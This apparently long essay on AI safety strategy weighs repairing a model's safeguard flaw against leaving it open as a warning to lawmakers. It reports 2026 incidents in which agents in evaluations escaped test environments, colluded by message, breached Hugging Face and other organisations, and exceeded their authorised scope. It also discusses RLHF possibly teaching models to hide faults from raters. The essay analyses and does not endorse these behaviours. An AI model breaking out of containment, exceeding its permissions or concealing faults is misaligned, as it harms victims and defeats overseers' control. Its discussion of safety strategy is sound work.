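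The public may need less persuading about regulating AI than about the risk of extinction. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June, in which 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. But it is easy to tell a pollster that dangerous machines should have off switches, and the institute advocates regulation. It also reports that support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on how the question was framed.

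The order in which a message raises its points may also matter. In July and August, the consultancy Engagious tested messages on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moving on to the recent case of OpenAI's model escaping its test environment, and ending with future catastrophe. The study was qualitative and had no control group, so it can suggest a script but can't show how many people that script would persuade. An advocate can use this order honestly, since the message still includes extinction.

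### Credibility and false alarms

A warning can persuade its first audience and still make the speaker less credible to the next one. The experiments on climate researchers' houses showed that a speaker's conduct affects credibility, and simply taking a political position might affect it too.

John Kotcher and colleagues tested this in 2017 with 1,235 American adults. Each read one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist, which ranged from plainly reporting a finding to endorsing a particular policy. Readers rated his credibility equally high in five of the six versions, including the one in which he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. They rated it lower only when he called for more nuclear power plants. Their trust in climate scientists as a group was about the same whichever version they read.

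So advocacy in itself did not hurt him, but advocating one policy did. By this standard, an AI researcher could probably call for outside testing without harm, but might be hurt by calling for a permanent worldwide halt. The experiment can't settle that, since it tested a single statement about climate policy by a stranger. It also didn't test how lawmakers respond to someone they have heard from for years.

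Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) reports a related worry from the commentator Anton Leicht, that a badly run popular movement could ruin the AI safety community's main assets. He thinks these are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation. The article also quotes organisers who think these assets have achieved too little without voters behind them.

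Being wrong may do more damage than being political. A climate scientist writing on the blog RealClimate recalled colleagues who had predicted that Arctic sea ice would soon disappear by extending a curve, with no physical basis. He was equally doubtful about scientists playing down bad news to keep the public hopeful. He thought nobody could predict the effects of a message well enough to make such tactics worthwhile.

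The best data on false alarms come from weather warnings. In a 2009 study, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed more people in places where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false alarm rate went with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. The study was observational, so other differences between the places could explain part of this. In a 2015 laboratory task, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had people decide whether to salt a town's roads on the advice of an imperfect forecasting aid. People followed the advice more and made better decisions when it included the probability of frost. Making false alarms slightly rarer did not noticeably increase how much they followed it.

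A town that ignores a correct tornado warning learns from the mistake, but nobody would survive to learn from ignoring a correct extinction warning. The public record of extinction warnings will therefore contain only apparent false alarms, even if the danger is real.

In 2023, after hundreds of prominent people had signed the statement on extinction risk from AI, some who shared their fear thought the alarm had succeeded too early. They worried that if dangerous systems were still decades away, the alarm would look silly by 2028, and politicians who had staked their reputations on it would be harder to persuade when the danger became acute. Others replied that AI would be so impressive by then that nobody would laugh. The counterargument was that people who benefit from a technology every day without seeing the predicted harm tend to conclude that it is safe.

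How much a quiet decade should count against an advocate depends on what she said. Suppose a lawmaker thinks that she and a sceptic are equally likely to be right. The sceptic puts the chance of a catastrophe within ten years at 1%, and she puts it at 20%. If nothing happens, the lawmaker's confidence in her should fall from 50% to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.99) ≈ 45%.

If she had said 90%, it should fall to

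0.1 / (0.1 + 0.99) ≈ 9%.

An advocate who believes the risk is 20% therefore has good reason to state the number and the period it covers, and to repeat them when a journalist leaves them out. If she believes it is 90%, she has to say so and accept that she may look foolish. Lawmakers may not remember either figure accurately ten years later.

### Disruptive tactics

Some campaigners block roads or damage property, partly to make their more moderate allies look reasonable. In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested whether this works in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and a second, sometimes radical, group in the same movement. They supported the moderate group more when the second group used radical tactics, because the moderates then seemed less extreme by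 comparison, even though their description had not changed. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect.

Evidence from a real protest supports the same conclusion. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after, and reported in 2024 that those who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate organisation. People were not randomly assigned to hear about the protest, so something else may have caused both changes. Greater support for a moderate organisation also does not necessarily lead to new laws.

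Campaigners against AI have rarely done anything so disruptive. A march on the companies' offices in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, by Transformer's estimate. On 10 April, somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had written online about extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages in a public chat group run by PauseAI. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Many people on social media cheered the attack, though most of them seem to have had little to do with AI safety.

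Nobody has shown that this attack helped the moderates, and people should reject arson regardless of the evidence on its effects. The experiments also give little reason to expect a benefit. The contrast works only if the audience can tell the two groups apart, which is harder when the suspect had posted in PauseAI's chat group.

### The incidents of 2026 as a natural test

Experiments with headlines can't show what happens when a real event alarms people, as one did in the summer of 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, the testing organisation formerly called ARC Evals, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on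 30 July that its own models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

The companies' own pauses followed most directly. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and Axios reported this along with its plan to rewrite its safety rules after the break-in. But OpenAI had another reason to be careful. On 7 August it had said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached its "critical" level of danger, and Reuters reported that it had paused some internal work because of this. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The most likely reason is its own breaches, which had happened during such evaluations.

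In September OpenAI again paused work, this time all other training and testing of its most capable models that involved tools. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that had got past a network filter on 20 September, while the Associated Press attributed it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved its next release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. That decision came after the July break-in, but the test results would have been sufficient reason without it.

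Official responses are harder to trace to the incidents. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September that was expressly about the Hugging Face breach. But the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of several AI companies, which an official confirmed on 30 September, had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, according to Axios. New York's law on the most capable AI models, which takes effect in January 2027, was final by April. The European Union's amendments entered into force on 27 July, two weeks after the break-in, but they postponed many of its rules for high-risk AI, so timing alone doesn't show that a law resulted from the alarm.

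On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and courts cannot enforce it. By the time of the signing, OpenAI had called for mandatory national regulation, but Trump had rejected binding guardrails, and that day he promised never to "stifle" AI. The British government's September update on AI included no bill on the most advanced models, and a week later a parliamentary committee was still asking for a comprehensive one. No government ordered the general halt that many campaigners want.

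The companies whose models had misbehaved stopped some of their work, while governments investigated and signed promises. Legislatures take longer than two months to pass anything, so this difference does not show that alarm moves companies but not governments. There is also no way to observe what either would have done in 2026 if the agents had stayed in their test environment. The companies knew far more about the incidents than the public did, and they may have been reacting to the breaches themselves, or to the prospect of lawsuits, rather than to anybody's alarm.

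Nobody staged these incidents to make a point, which also sets them apart from an advocate's warning. A lawmaker who has seen an actual break-in no longer has to act on a forecast, and can't dismiss the break-in as a campaigner's trick. The safety team's demonstration would have some of that force because the flaw it shows is real, but it would have no victim like Hugging Face to confirm the story.

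### Pressure to look safe

Even when alarm moves companies, it may move them towards the wrong things. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2023 that public campaigning for a pause would make companies spend effort on looking good rather than doing good. The best research on making AI systems pursue the right goals is technical and hard to explain, he wrote, so a company under pressure would prefer work the public could appreciate. At the extreme, it might replace its safety team with compliance and public relations staff. He expected governments to do something similar, and compared the result to bans on plastic straws.

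Shah wanted a pause that would begin when tests showed a model to be dangerous, but he thought the public would demand an immediate halt instead, because conditions are hard to convey in a slogan. He also feared that AI would become so controversial that governments could no longer act. But he granted that public pressure would get more done, which he considered a huge advantage.

Some of what happened in 2026 fits his prediction. The voluntary accord let its signatories look responsible without giving up much. Anthropic's halt to external evaluations fits less clearly. It prevents further embarrassing breaches, but with fewer such tests the company may also learn less about what its models can do. He would also worry about the popularity of a guaranteed off switch in the June survey, because an off switch is easy to demand and possibly nobody knows how to build one that a very capable system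 could not get around.

Other events fit less well. Pausing training and shelving a flagship model are expensive, and a company that cared only about its image could have done something cheaper. Both decisions also resemble the conditional pause that Shah wanted, because they followed evidence about particular models. However, OpenAI seems to have made them after things had gone wrong rather than at a threshold it had set beforehand. The issue also had not become partisan by June, when 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans supported the off switch, according to the AI Policy Institute.

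It is unclear whether OpenAI's August pause made anyone safer. The company restarted its largest training run on 28 August, and the agent that slipped past the network filter did so about three weeks later. Shah might say that the company had done only enough to reassure people. OpenAI could answer that containing such agents is difficult, and that it found the failure and stopped the affected run. Judging between these views would require knowing how much of the companies' safety work after July went into things that no journalist or senator would notice. The embedded evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could find that out if the companies let them examine the work.

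## Comparing a warning with the work it displaces

Nobody knows how often a demonstration like the safety team's leads to a law, so the team has to guess. It will guess better if it estimates a few quantities separately and then combines them. Let *d* be the amount by which the repair would lower the risk from AI. The demonstration works less directly. It has some probability, *p*, of triggering a response that would not otherwise have come, such as a new law, and that response would lower the risk by *r*. It also costs the team some credibility, which raises the risk by *c* because people will be slower to believe its next warning. On average, then, the demonstration lowers the risk by

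*p* × *r* − *c*.

If this is smaller than *d*, the demonstration is less effective than the repair.

### The unrepaired flaw in numbers

Suppose the repair would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.10 percentage points, from 20% to 19.9%. The team thinks the demonstration has a 2% chance of producing a law that lowers it by 4 points, and puts the cost in credibility at 0.01 points. These figures are only illustrative, and the real ones could easily be ten times larger or smaller. With them, the demonstration is worth

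0.02 × 4 − 0.01 = 0.07 points,

so the team should do the repair.

The demonstration would break even if *p* were (0.10 + 0.01) / 4, or 2.75%. A team that put the chance at 2% would start on the repair, and one that put it at 3% would choose the demonstration, but nobody can reliably estimate *p* that precisely. The experiments on alarming messages hardly help, because they measured beliefs and intentions, not whether anyone passed a law.

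With the original figures, the demonstration is 0.03 points behind the repair. The table shows how far ahead or behind it would be if the team halved or doubled just one estimate.

| Estimate changed | Halved | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, the chance of a response | −0.07 | +0.05 |
| *r*, the benefit of the response | −0.07 | +0.05 |
| *c*, the cost in credibility | −0.025 | −0.04 |
| *d*, the benefit of the repair | +0.02 | −0.13 |

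Credibility seems unimportant here only because the team has little else to warn about. Suppose the demonstration makes people 5% less likely to act on the next warning. If that warning would have been worth 0.20 points, the loss is 0.01. But if one of the engineers is the person lawmakers will call when a much more dangerous model appears, her next warning might be worth 4 points. The loss would then be 0.20 points, and the demonstration would do more harm than good.

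The team also has to count the benefit of the repair carefully. If another team would close the gap next month anyway, the repair adds only a month of protection. Most people harmed by a flaw like this will be victims of something like fraud, which hardly affects the chance of a catastrophe. If the team measures only that chance, the repair may seem worth almost nothing, and the demonstration will rank higher because the team has left out the fraud victims. A team that cares about them has to weigh their losses against changes in the chance of a catastrophe, even though the comparison is awkward.

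### Safety work that may hasten the danger

So far the comparison has assumed that the repair does only good. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, challenged this assumption for a large class of safety work. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can recognise and understand it. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a blind spot that many people share. He admits that most problems fall somewhere in between. His argument goes like this:

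1. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI system, or allow its release, while they can see that it has an unsolved safety problem.
2. They may well release a system whose unsolved problems they can't see.
3. Solving a visible problem therefore removes a reason to wait, and brings forward the release of AI that matches or surpasses humans.
4. An earlier release leaves less time to deal with the obscure problems.
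5. So, as far as human survival is concerned, work on highly visible problems does little good and may do harm, much as work on making AI more capable does.

Dai concludes that the most valuable work is making obscure problems visible. He considers this almost as good as solving them, because leaders who understood them would wait. Solving an obscure problem directly is less promising, since a company is unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem it doesn't recognise.

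The argument came to him one morning when he was trying to work out why he felt bad about Carlsmith joining Anthropic. He had often said he wanted more philosophers to work on AI safety, but he realised that he really wanted them to work on the obscure problems, many of which are philosophical. He has written a good deal about one of these problems, whether AI systems will be any good at philosophy. This could matter if people come to rely on their advice about what is worth wanting.

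Suppose the repair lets the company release its next model a week sooner, and each week of extra preparation lowers risk by 0.05 points. The repair's net value then falls from 0.10 to 0.05 points, so the demonstration, at 0.07, is the better choice.

But the company released the current model with the flaw in it. Fixing the flaw would speed up the next model's release only if the company were now holding that model back because of it. That is possible, especially if the flaw has since become an embarrassment, but the team would need some evidence of it.

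If one repair reassures leaders, the law the team hopes for, which would make every company repair such flaws, should reassure them too, so the team has to lower *r*. The demonstration stays ahead as long as *r* is more than 3 points, since 0.02 × 3 − 0.01 = 0.05.

Dai might not want the team to spend its year on this demonstration either, because the flaw is already easy to understand. Lawmakers who come to see AI risk as a matter of faulty safeguards may relax once the companies have fixed them. Dai similarly complains that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works, focuses too heavily on the danger of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals and taking over. If somebody solved that problem, the public would see no further reason to hold AI back, although many obscure dangers would remain. In his view, a team that wanted to spend the year on a warning should probably choose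 a problem that lawmakers don't already understand.

### Objections and Dai's replies

Several commenters doubted that leaders wait for visible problems to be solved. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another thought that competition would lead companies to release a system even if somebody had clearly shown them a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems.

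Dai replied that one could restate the argument in terms of problems that do delay a release. For most companies, he suggested, these include models that help terrorists build biological weapons or say they want to exterminate humanity. In a more recent example, from September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model that had strayed beyond its authorised scope. Fixing this behaviour will probably bring the model's release forward.

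This reply saves the argument by narrowing it to problems that would make a particular company wait, which probably excludes most routine repairs. The reply also leaves less reason to expect much from warnings, because if leaders ignore many of the dangers they can already see, pointing out another may not slow them down either.

A commenter on Dai's follow-up, *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize* (2025), went further, saying he had lost faith in getting decision-makers to understand anything that it isn't profitable for them to understand. He argued that companies follow the profit motive even if their leaders are worried, because investors will press or replace a leader who slows down. He proposed reducing the companies' power from outside, through protests and court cases. Someone else replied that the heads of the leading companies would gladly accept a solution to losing control of AI,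 because losing control would kill them too. Dai was unsure how much of the trouble comes from mistakes and how much from conflicting interests. He agreed that markets are a problem, and thought governments would have to override them with regulation or international agreements. On that view, warnings to voters and officials have a purpose even if the companies won't listen.

Another commenter distrusted the argument because of its form. It tells people not to do something plainly good because others will respond badly, and the standard reply to such arguments is that "good things are good". If the bad response is the real problem, perhaps people should work on that. (He added that he didn't necessarily endorse these replies.)

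Dai answered that people in AI safety already accept the same form of argument when they object to making AI more capable. The commenter thought that case was different because the researchers are building the dangerous thing themselves. Dai replied that a more capable system also does harm only if somebody releases it too early or fails to secure it. Dai added that its builders could equally say that good things are good, since everyone would like AI to eventually be both safe and capable.

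He is right that the slogan can't be a general rule. It is still a reasonable place to start, because closing the gap will almost certainly protect someone, whereas predicting an earlier release means guessing how a company will behave. An engineer who wants to skip the repair for Dai's reasons should be able to say which release the repair would speed up.

Carlsmith's job is a good test of this. One commenter thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic would delay a model because the document describing its character was poor. Without Carlsmith, he argued, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon and the document would be worse. He also thought that problems are often easiest to solve once they are visible, because researchers can then run experiments on them, and that avoiding them at that point could mean missing the best opportunity to solve them.

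Working on visible problems may also help with obscure ones. Christiano had defended work on making current models behave, partly because it is practice for controlling much more capable ones. Dai questioned how promising the existing plans for those later models were, and asked whether there were even more obscure problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

Other researchers think obscure problems will become visible without much help. As AI systems grow more capable, their faults may become obvious to everyone, and then it would be most useful to have solutions ready. Dai, however, expects some philosophical problems to stay obscure until it is too late. A sceptic argued that a problem probably doesn't lead to catastrophe if people have discussed it for years and nobody has produced a clear story of how it would.

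John Wentworth, who also studies AI risk, was less worried than Dai about false confidence, but thought that work on visible problems often makes the obscure ones worse. His main example was training models on human ratings of their answers. This makes a model more pleasant to use but might also teach it to hide faults that raters would penalize. If so, a repair can do harm even when it doesn't change any release date, and the team should ask whether it is removing the fault or only making it harder to notice.

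### Errors that favour the answer one wants

An engineer who likes repairing things will be tempted to count the gap she closes and ignore the law she might have inspired and any release she hastens. A campaigner can likewise count the law but leave out the criminals who learn a trick from his demonstration and the users who suffer in the meantime. Both will feel they have been rigorous because every number they included was reasonable.

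The campaigner is also likely to overrate his message, because it persuaded him and probably his friends. But a demonstration lowers risk only if journalists cover it, a lawmaker takes up the cause, the legislature passes a bill, and the law is a good one. If each stage has a 40% chance given the one before, *p* is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, and the repair is worth slightly more than the demonstration. If he says 50% each time, which few people would call unrealistic, *p* more than doubles to about 6.3%, and the demonstration is worth more than twice as much as the repair. At 30%, it is worth less than a third as much as the repair.

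He may also claim credit for responses that would have happened anyway. After the break-in at Hugging Face, some lawmakers were going to investigate AI companies whether or not a safety team showed them another flaw. *p* should therefore be only the amount by which the warning raises the chance of a response.

People who do direct work have their own reasons to be overconfident. Dai, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, worries about movements that set out to solve problems such as manipulation by AI without admitting early on that a solution may take decades. Once people's status and livelihoods depend on their solutions, they tend to believe in them too much, which makes a pause harder to get. An engineer who has spent a career repairing safeguards may likewise be slow to conclude that repairs achieve little. The team could ask one person who favours the repair and one who favours the demonstration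 to estimate all four quantities separately, before anyone works out the break-even point. If their estimates differ by a factor of ten, the team will know not to rely much on the calculation.

### Why one optimist may be enough

A group can make the wrong choice even if none of its members is biased. Suppose five engineers know about the flaw, and any one of them could take it to the press and so commit the whole team to the demonstration. Each would do this only if she thought the demonstration was better than the repair. In the original example it is 0.03 points worse. Suppose the engineers' estimates are right on average, but each contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.03 points. One engineer alone then has a 16% chance of wrongly preferring the demonstration. The chance that at least one of the five does so is

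1 − (1 − 0.16)⁵ ≈ 58%.

Each member was likely to get the answer right, but the team will probably end up with the worse plan. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act for everyone, the member most optimistic about the act decides, and the larger the group, the more optimistic that person is likely to be. This resembles the winner's curse at an auction, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value.

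It also works in reverse. If any of the five could quietly repair the flaw, the engineer with the lowest opinion of the demonstration could stop it. Bostrom and colleagues compare this kind of spoiling to a veto in the United Nations Security Council. Whether the flaw is demonstrated or repaired may then depend mostly on whether the most optimistic or the most pessimistic engineer acts first.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The engineers could share what they know and, if they still disagree, vote and accept the result. An engineer who can't consult the others could imagine the vote and act only if she thinks she would win, or she could require a larger margin before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate this margin for a model in which initiatives are as likely to be good as bad, and the errors are about as large as the real differences in value. Each of two people should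 act only if her own estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and each of four only if hers is at least 1 standard deviation above zero. On the scale of the example, each of four engineers should go to the press only if she thinks the demonstration is at least 0.03 points better than the repair.

A rule like this would have kept some famous dissenters quiet. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes the original paper's admission that history doesn't clearly support conformity. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the dissenters who turned out well and forget the rest. Past societies may also have been so hostile to dissent that the curse helped them by offsetting that hostility.

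That last point matters for AI safety, where some people have discouraged each other from saying alarming things. If the pressure to keep quiet is strong, those who are optimistic about speaking out may only be correcting for it. The curse is also a much better reason for caution about some acts than others. A researcher who publishes her estimate of the danger mostly risks her own reputation, and her colleagues can contradict her the next day. But if she publishes a working method of defeating a model's safeguards, nobody can withdraw it from the people who have seen it.

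She can also treat other people's silence as evidence. If many capable people have known about the flaw for a year and none has gone to the press, they may know something she doesn't. But their silence is weak evidence if they merely feared for their jobs. In the comments on *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reader argued that learning from other people's behaviour in this way is already a kind of conformity, and the post's writer broadly agreed.

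### Reasons to warn even when it does less good

If the team has allowed for all of this and still expects the repair to do more good than the warning, some people would give the warning anyway, for reasons that don't depend on its results.

People who warn of a danger may think the public has a right to know about it and decide what to do. In the late 1970s, the staff of the *Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published it. They thought secrecy let a small security elite decide nuclear policy without proper public scrutiny. But according to Bostrom and colleagues, they also argued that the benefit of more scrutiny outweighed the harm of helping countries such as India and Pakistan get the bomb, so even they justified publishing partly by its expected results.

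For this right to justify the demonstration, it must entitle people to more than a plain statement. A doctor owes her patient the diagnosis, even if he would be happier without it, but she doesn't owe him a year of explaining it while his treatment waits. The team could publish what it knows about the flaw, without the details that criminals need, and what it fears from later models. That might take a week, and the team could then repair the flaw. The right supports spending a year on the demonstration only if people could not understand the danger any other way.

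A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, will add that *p* × *r* already includes the benefit of informing people, because informed people tend to make better decisions, so treating it as a right as well would count it twice. The defender of the right can answer that people are entitled to make their own decisions about their lives, even bad ones. This is a serious answer that the calculation can't refute. But the model's users are part of the public too, and the team has not asked them whether they would rather have the demonstration or the repair.

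Personal integrity is a different kind of reason. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but badly needs work and could get a job researching them. If he refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and the research will go faster. Williams thought it was a mistake to settle the matter by comparing results, because that leaves out what it would mean for George to work on weapons he opposes.

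For integrity to favour the demonstration, the engineer would have to show that doing the repair betrays her convictions. Unlike George, who objects to weapons, she has no objection to closing security gaps. She might have a better case if the company asked her to make its next model more capable. She may feel like a fraud while repairing safeguards, but that is probably because she is staying silent, and she can end her silence by speaking. The consequentialist will also ask who bears the burden of her integrity. She bears most of it herself if she gives up her salary to campaign, but users bear it if she postpones the repair to stay true to herself.

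Finally, someone may think that a truth this important deserves expression whether or not anybody responds. A consequentialist can accept that expressing it is good in itself and ask how good. In the example, choosing the demonstration leaves the risk 0.03 percentage points higher. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, that is an expected 2.4 million more deaths. The figures are invented, but anyone who relies on this reason has to show that expressing the truth is worth a loss of roughly that kind, and that a speech or an open letter would not express it with a much smaller loss.

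The argument is more persuasive when the advocate has nothing more useful to do, for example because the company has dismissed her and she can no longer repair anything. But then *d* is zero, so the warning is also the more effective choice if it does even a little good.

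## Leaving a repairable problem in place as a warning

The safety team has so far left the flaw open only because it spent the year on the demonstration. If a colleague offers to fix the flaw over a weekend, the team will accept if all it lacked was time. But if its warning depends on the flaw, it will ask her to wait until the lawmakers have seen it, and criminals can keep exploiting it in the meantime.

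People in AI safety have argued for years about whether researchers should avoid fixing the faults of current models because fixing them would make people worry less about future ones. This is a milder version of leaving a repairable problem in place as a warning, which few of them have proposed outright.

### The dispute over human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers usually train a second model to predict those judgements, then adjust the language model to give answers the second model rates highly.

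Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. Critics told him that RLHF covers up problems, because it trains a model to avoid what looks bad to raters, and some bad behavior looks fine. They also feared that a well-behaved model would give companies a false sense of security, so they would never look for a deeper repair. Christiano answered both complaints in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023).

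He pointed out that researchers can still study models trained without human feedback, or train one with weak raters and have stronger raters check the results. He also thought the method made it easier to study the failures that matter most, in which a model misleads or overpowers the people who judge it.

As for false security, he thought the critics were too optimistic in assuming that companies without an easy fix would be forced to look for a deep one. He expected a company that ran into such a problem to use human feedback a little later, or to try some cruder trick that worked nearly as well. Similarly, if the safety team's demonstration embarrassed the company, the managers would probably tell somebody to fix that particular problem, and the company would end up, a year late, with the repair that the team could have made in the first place.

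Christiano also argued that delay makes later change more abrupt. While models are awkward to use, people underestimate what they can do, and progress slows. When somebody makes them usable, everyone notices at once and progress speeds up sharply. He preferred a gradual approach because he expected most of the useful safety work to happen once researchers have systems that are close to dangerous.

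*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* disputes this, arguing that nobody can separate closing such a gap from discovering new abilities. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to reason step by step before it answers. For a few years, hardly anyone outside a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon knew of this technique. Once it became public, companies trained their models to use it and the models became much more capable, so the years of obscurity had delayed this advance. A commenter replied that Christiano had never denied this drawback, and had only said there was also a benefit. Another thought that closing a gap early is clearly good only if somebody is almost certain to close it anyway and closing it early attracts no extra money or research. These arguments have little bearing on a single hole in a model's safeguards, since closing it wouldn't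 reveal major new abilities.

Christiano had a broader objection to slowing AI by leaving models bad at doing what people want. He compared this strategy to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes hurt more and the public opposes new ones. That might suit someone who only wants lower taxes, but someone who cares about the damage taxes do would be adding to that damage in the hope of a political reward.

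The comparison fits the safety team well, because users suffer while the flaw remains and the repair would end their trouble. It fits the critics of human feedback less well if they are right that the method only hides faults. They are more like someone who doesn't want higher taxes but objects to employers deducting tax from wages, because workers then stop noticing how much they pay. Before applying Christiano's analogy, one has to know whether the repair removes the fault or just its symptoms.

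The release of ChatGPT in 2022 is some evidence against the view that better-behaved models make people complacent. OpenAI had used human feedback to train it. The people who argued about Christiano's post disagreed over how much of its success was due to that, but they agreed that its impact was enormous. Christiano thought ChatGPT startled people because they had not noticed how good earlier models already were. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, says she felt the danger when she first saw ChatGPT hold a conversation. It was easier to use than earlier models, and it alarmed her more than they had.

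### The case for stopping safety research

By 2024 some people were arguing that AI safety research should stop. They said that today's systems fail in ways people can see and manage, but that as researchers repair these failures, the remaining ones become harder to see and will eventually be beyond anyone's ability to understand or fix. On this view, an engineer who fixes a visible failure has mainly removed evidence that the system is unsafe. Wei Dai had a related worry about visible problems, but he proposed working on the obscure ones.

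The argument has some force because a company that trains its models against every misbehaviour it observes should eventually observe very little. That could mean that it has removed the causes, or that the model now misbehaves only where nobody looks.

Anthropic has described an approach that relies on the first possibility. Its researchers would look for warning signs that a model is pursuing the wrong ends, return to an earlier stage of training when they find substantial ones, and repeat this until the signs disappear. Anthropic hypothesizes, though it says it is not certain, that this will probably take a reasonably small number of rounds and that the resulting model is then very likely to be sound. Someone who wants safety research to stop would become more worried when the signs disappeared.

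To find out who is right, researchers can reserve some tests that nobody trains against, or make a copy of the model without a particular repair and see which faults return. Neither method is conclusive. A model might, for example, pass the reserved tests for the wrong reasons. But both keep the evidence available without leaving the public version broken.

People on several sides of this dispute compare AI to aviation. *Nicholas Decker in Hell* quotes the economics blogger Nicholas Decker, who says there is no grand theory of why aeroplanes crash and engineers make flying safer by patching little problems. He expects the same of AI, and doubts that anyone will discover much without working on the actual systems. If he is right, stopping the repairs would stop the only process that makes AI safer. The researcher Jan Kulveit draws a different lesson in *AI control may increase existential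 risk*. He says experts knew about aviation's underlying faults, but governments acted effectively only after people had died.

Unlike a cracked wing, a model might get better at passing inspections through training, and this difference matters to the people who want research to stop. It is a good reason to distrust a clean record, but a weaker reason to stop repairing things. The researchers most likely to stop would be those persuaded by the argument, who are also the most worried about hidden faults. Companies' product engineers would still fix whatever customers complained about, so the visible failures would disappear anyway, and fewer people would be looking for the hidden ones.

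### What an audience learns from an unrepaired failure

A failure that has gone unrepaired for a long time usually suggests that it is hard to repair. Suppose a lawmaker thinks there is a 30% chance that flaws like the team's are hard to fix, and assumes that capable engineers have been trying. If the flaw is hard, there is a 90% chance that they would have failed by now, and if it is easy, a 20% chance. When he learns that the flaw is still open, he should raise his estimate that it is hard to

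(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 66%.

If nobody has tried, the flaw would still be open whether it was hard or easy. Both chances are then 100%, and his estimate should stay at

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7) = 30%.

The extra 36 points come entirely from work that he wrongly believes somebody did. If he thought the engineers were as likely to have tried as not, he should end up at about 40%. The team knows how to close this gap, so its own figure would be near zero.

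If a team holds back its effort to fix a model so that a lawmaker will misunderstand why it fails, the team deceives him through an act, like Kant's man who packs his luggage so that others will think he is leaving on a trip. This differs from showing the lawmaker only the most frightening of 200 tests, because he may know exactly how often the model fails and still be wrong about why.

The remedy is to tell him. He should go back to 30% if the team says "we haven't tried to fix this", and drop almost to zero if it says "we know how to fix this". Telling him ends the deception, but it also removes whatever alarm depended on the flaw being hard to repair.

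Some alarm may remain, because the company did release a model with a gap in its safeguards. How much the gap reveals about the company depends on why it is still open. If the managers refused to give the team time to repair it, the gap is honest evidence that the company neglects its users, and the team strengthens its case by explaining what happened. But if the team turned down the time, it can't present the gap as the company's neglect, because the team itself chose to leave it open.

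The same reasoning applies to researchers who give up safety work in general. If they stopped quietly, the public would see failures accumulate and might conclude that nobody can make AI safe. That may be true, but the failures would be poor evidence for it. If they announced that they were stopping and explained why, they would deceive nobody. People might still be alarmed, as they would be by a strike of nuclear inspectors, but they would be reacting to what experts actually believe. Even so, the announcement would not help anyone who was hurt while the work was stopped.

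### Harm to the people who are exposed

Suppose the team is completely open with the lawmakers, and the lawmakers remain worried. Criminals are still using the gap, and the team may be wronging the victims even though it has deceived no one.

The team could answer that it is only allowing harm, which many people think is less bad than doing it. That answer works better for a stranger who happens to notice the flaw than for people who work for the company that deployed the model. If a manufacturer learns that its stoves leak gas and doesn't repair them, it can't say that it merely allowed the resulting fires, because it made the stoves, it can fix the valves, and its customers bought them on the understanding that somebody had checked them.

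Another way to judge the plan is by what the team intends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* sets out the principle that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even if it would be wrong to cause that harm as a means to the same end. In the usual example, one wartime pilot bombs a weapons factory, foreseeing that civilians nearby will die, while another kills the same number of civilians in order to break the enemy's will. The entry warns against confusing this distinction with the one between doing and allowing, because people can also allow a harm on purpose.

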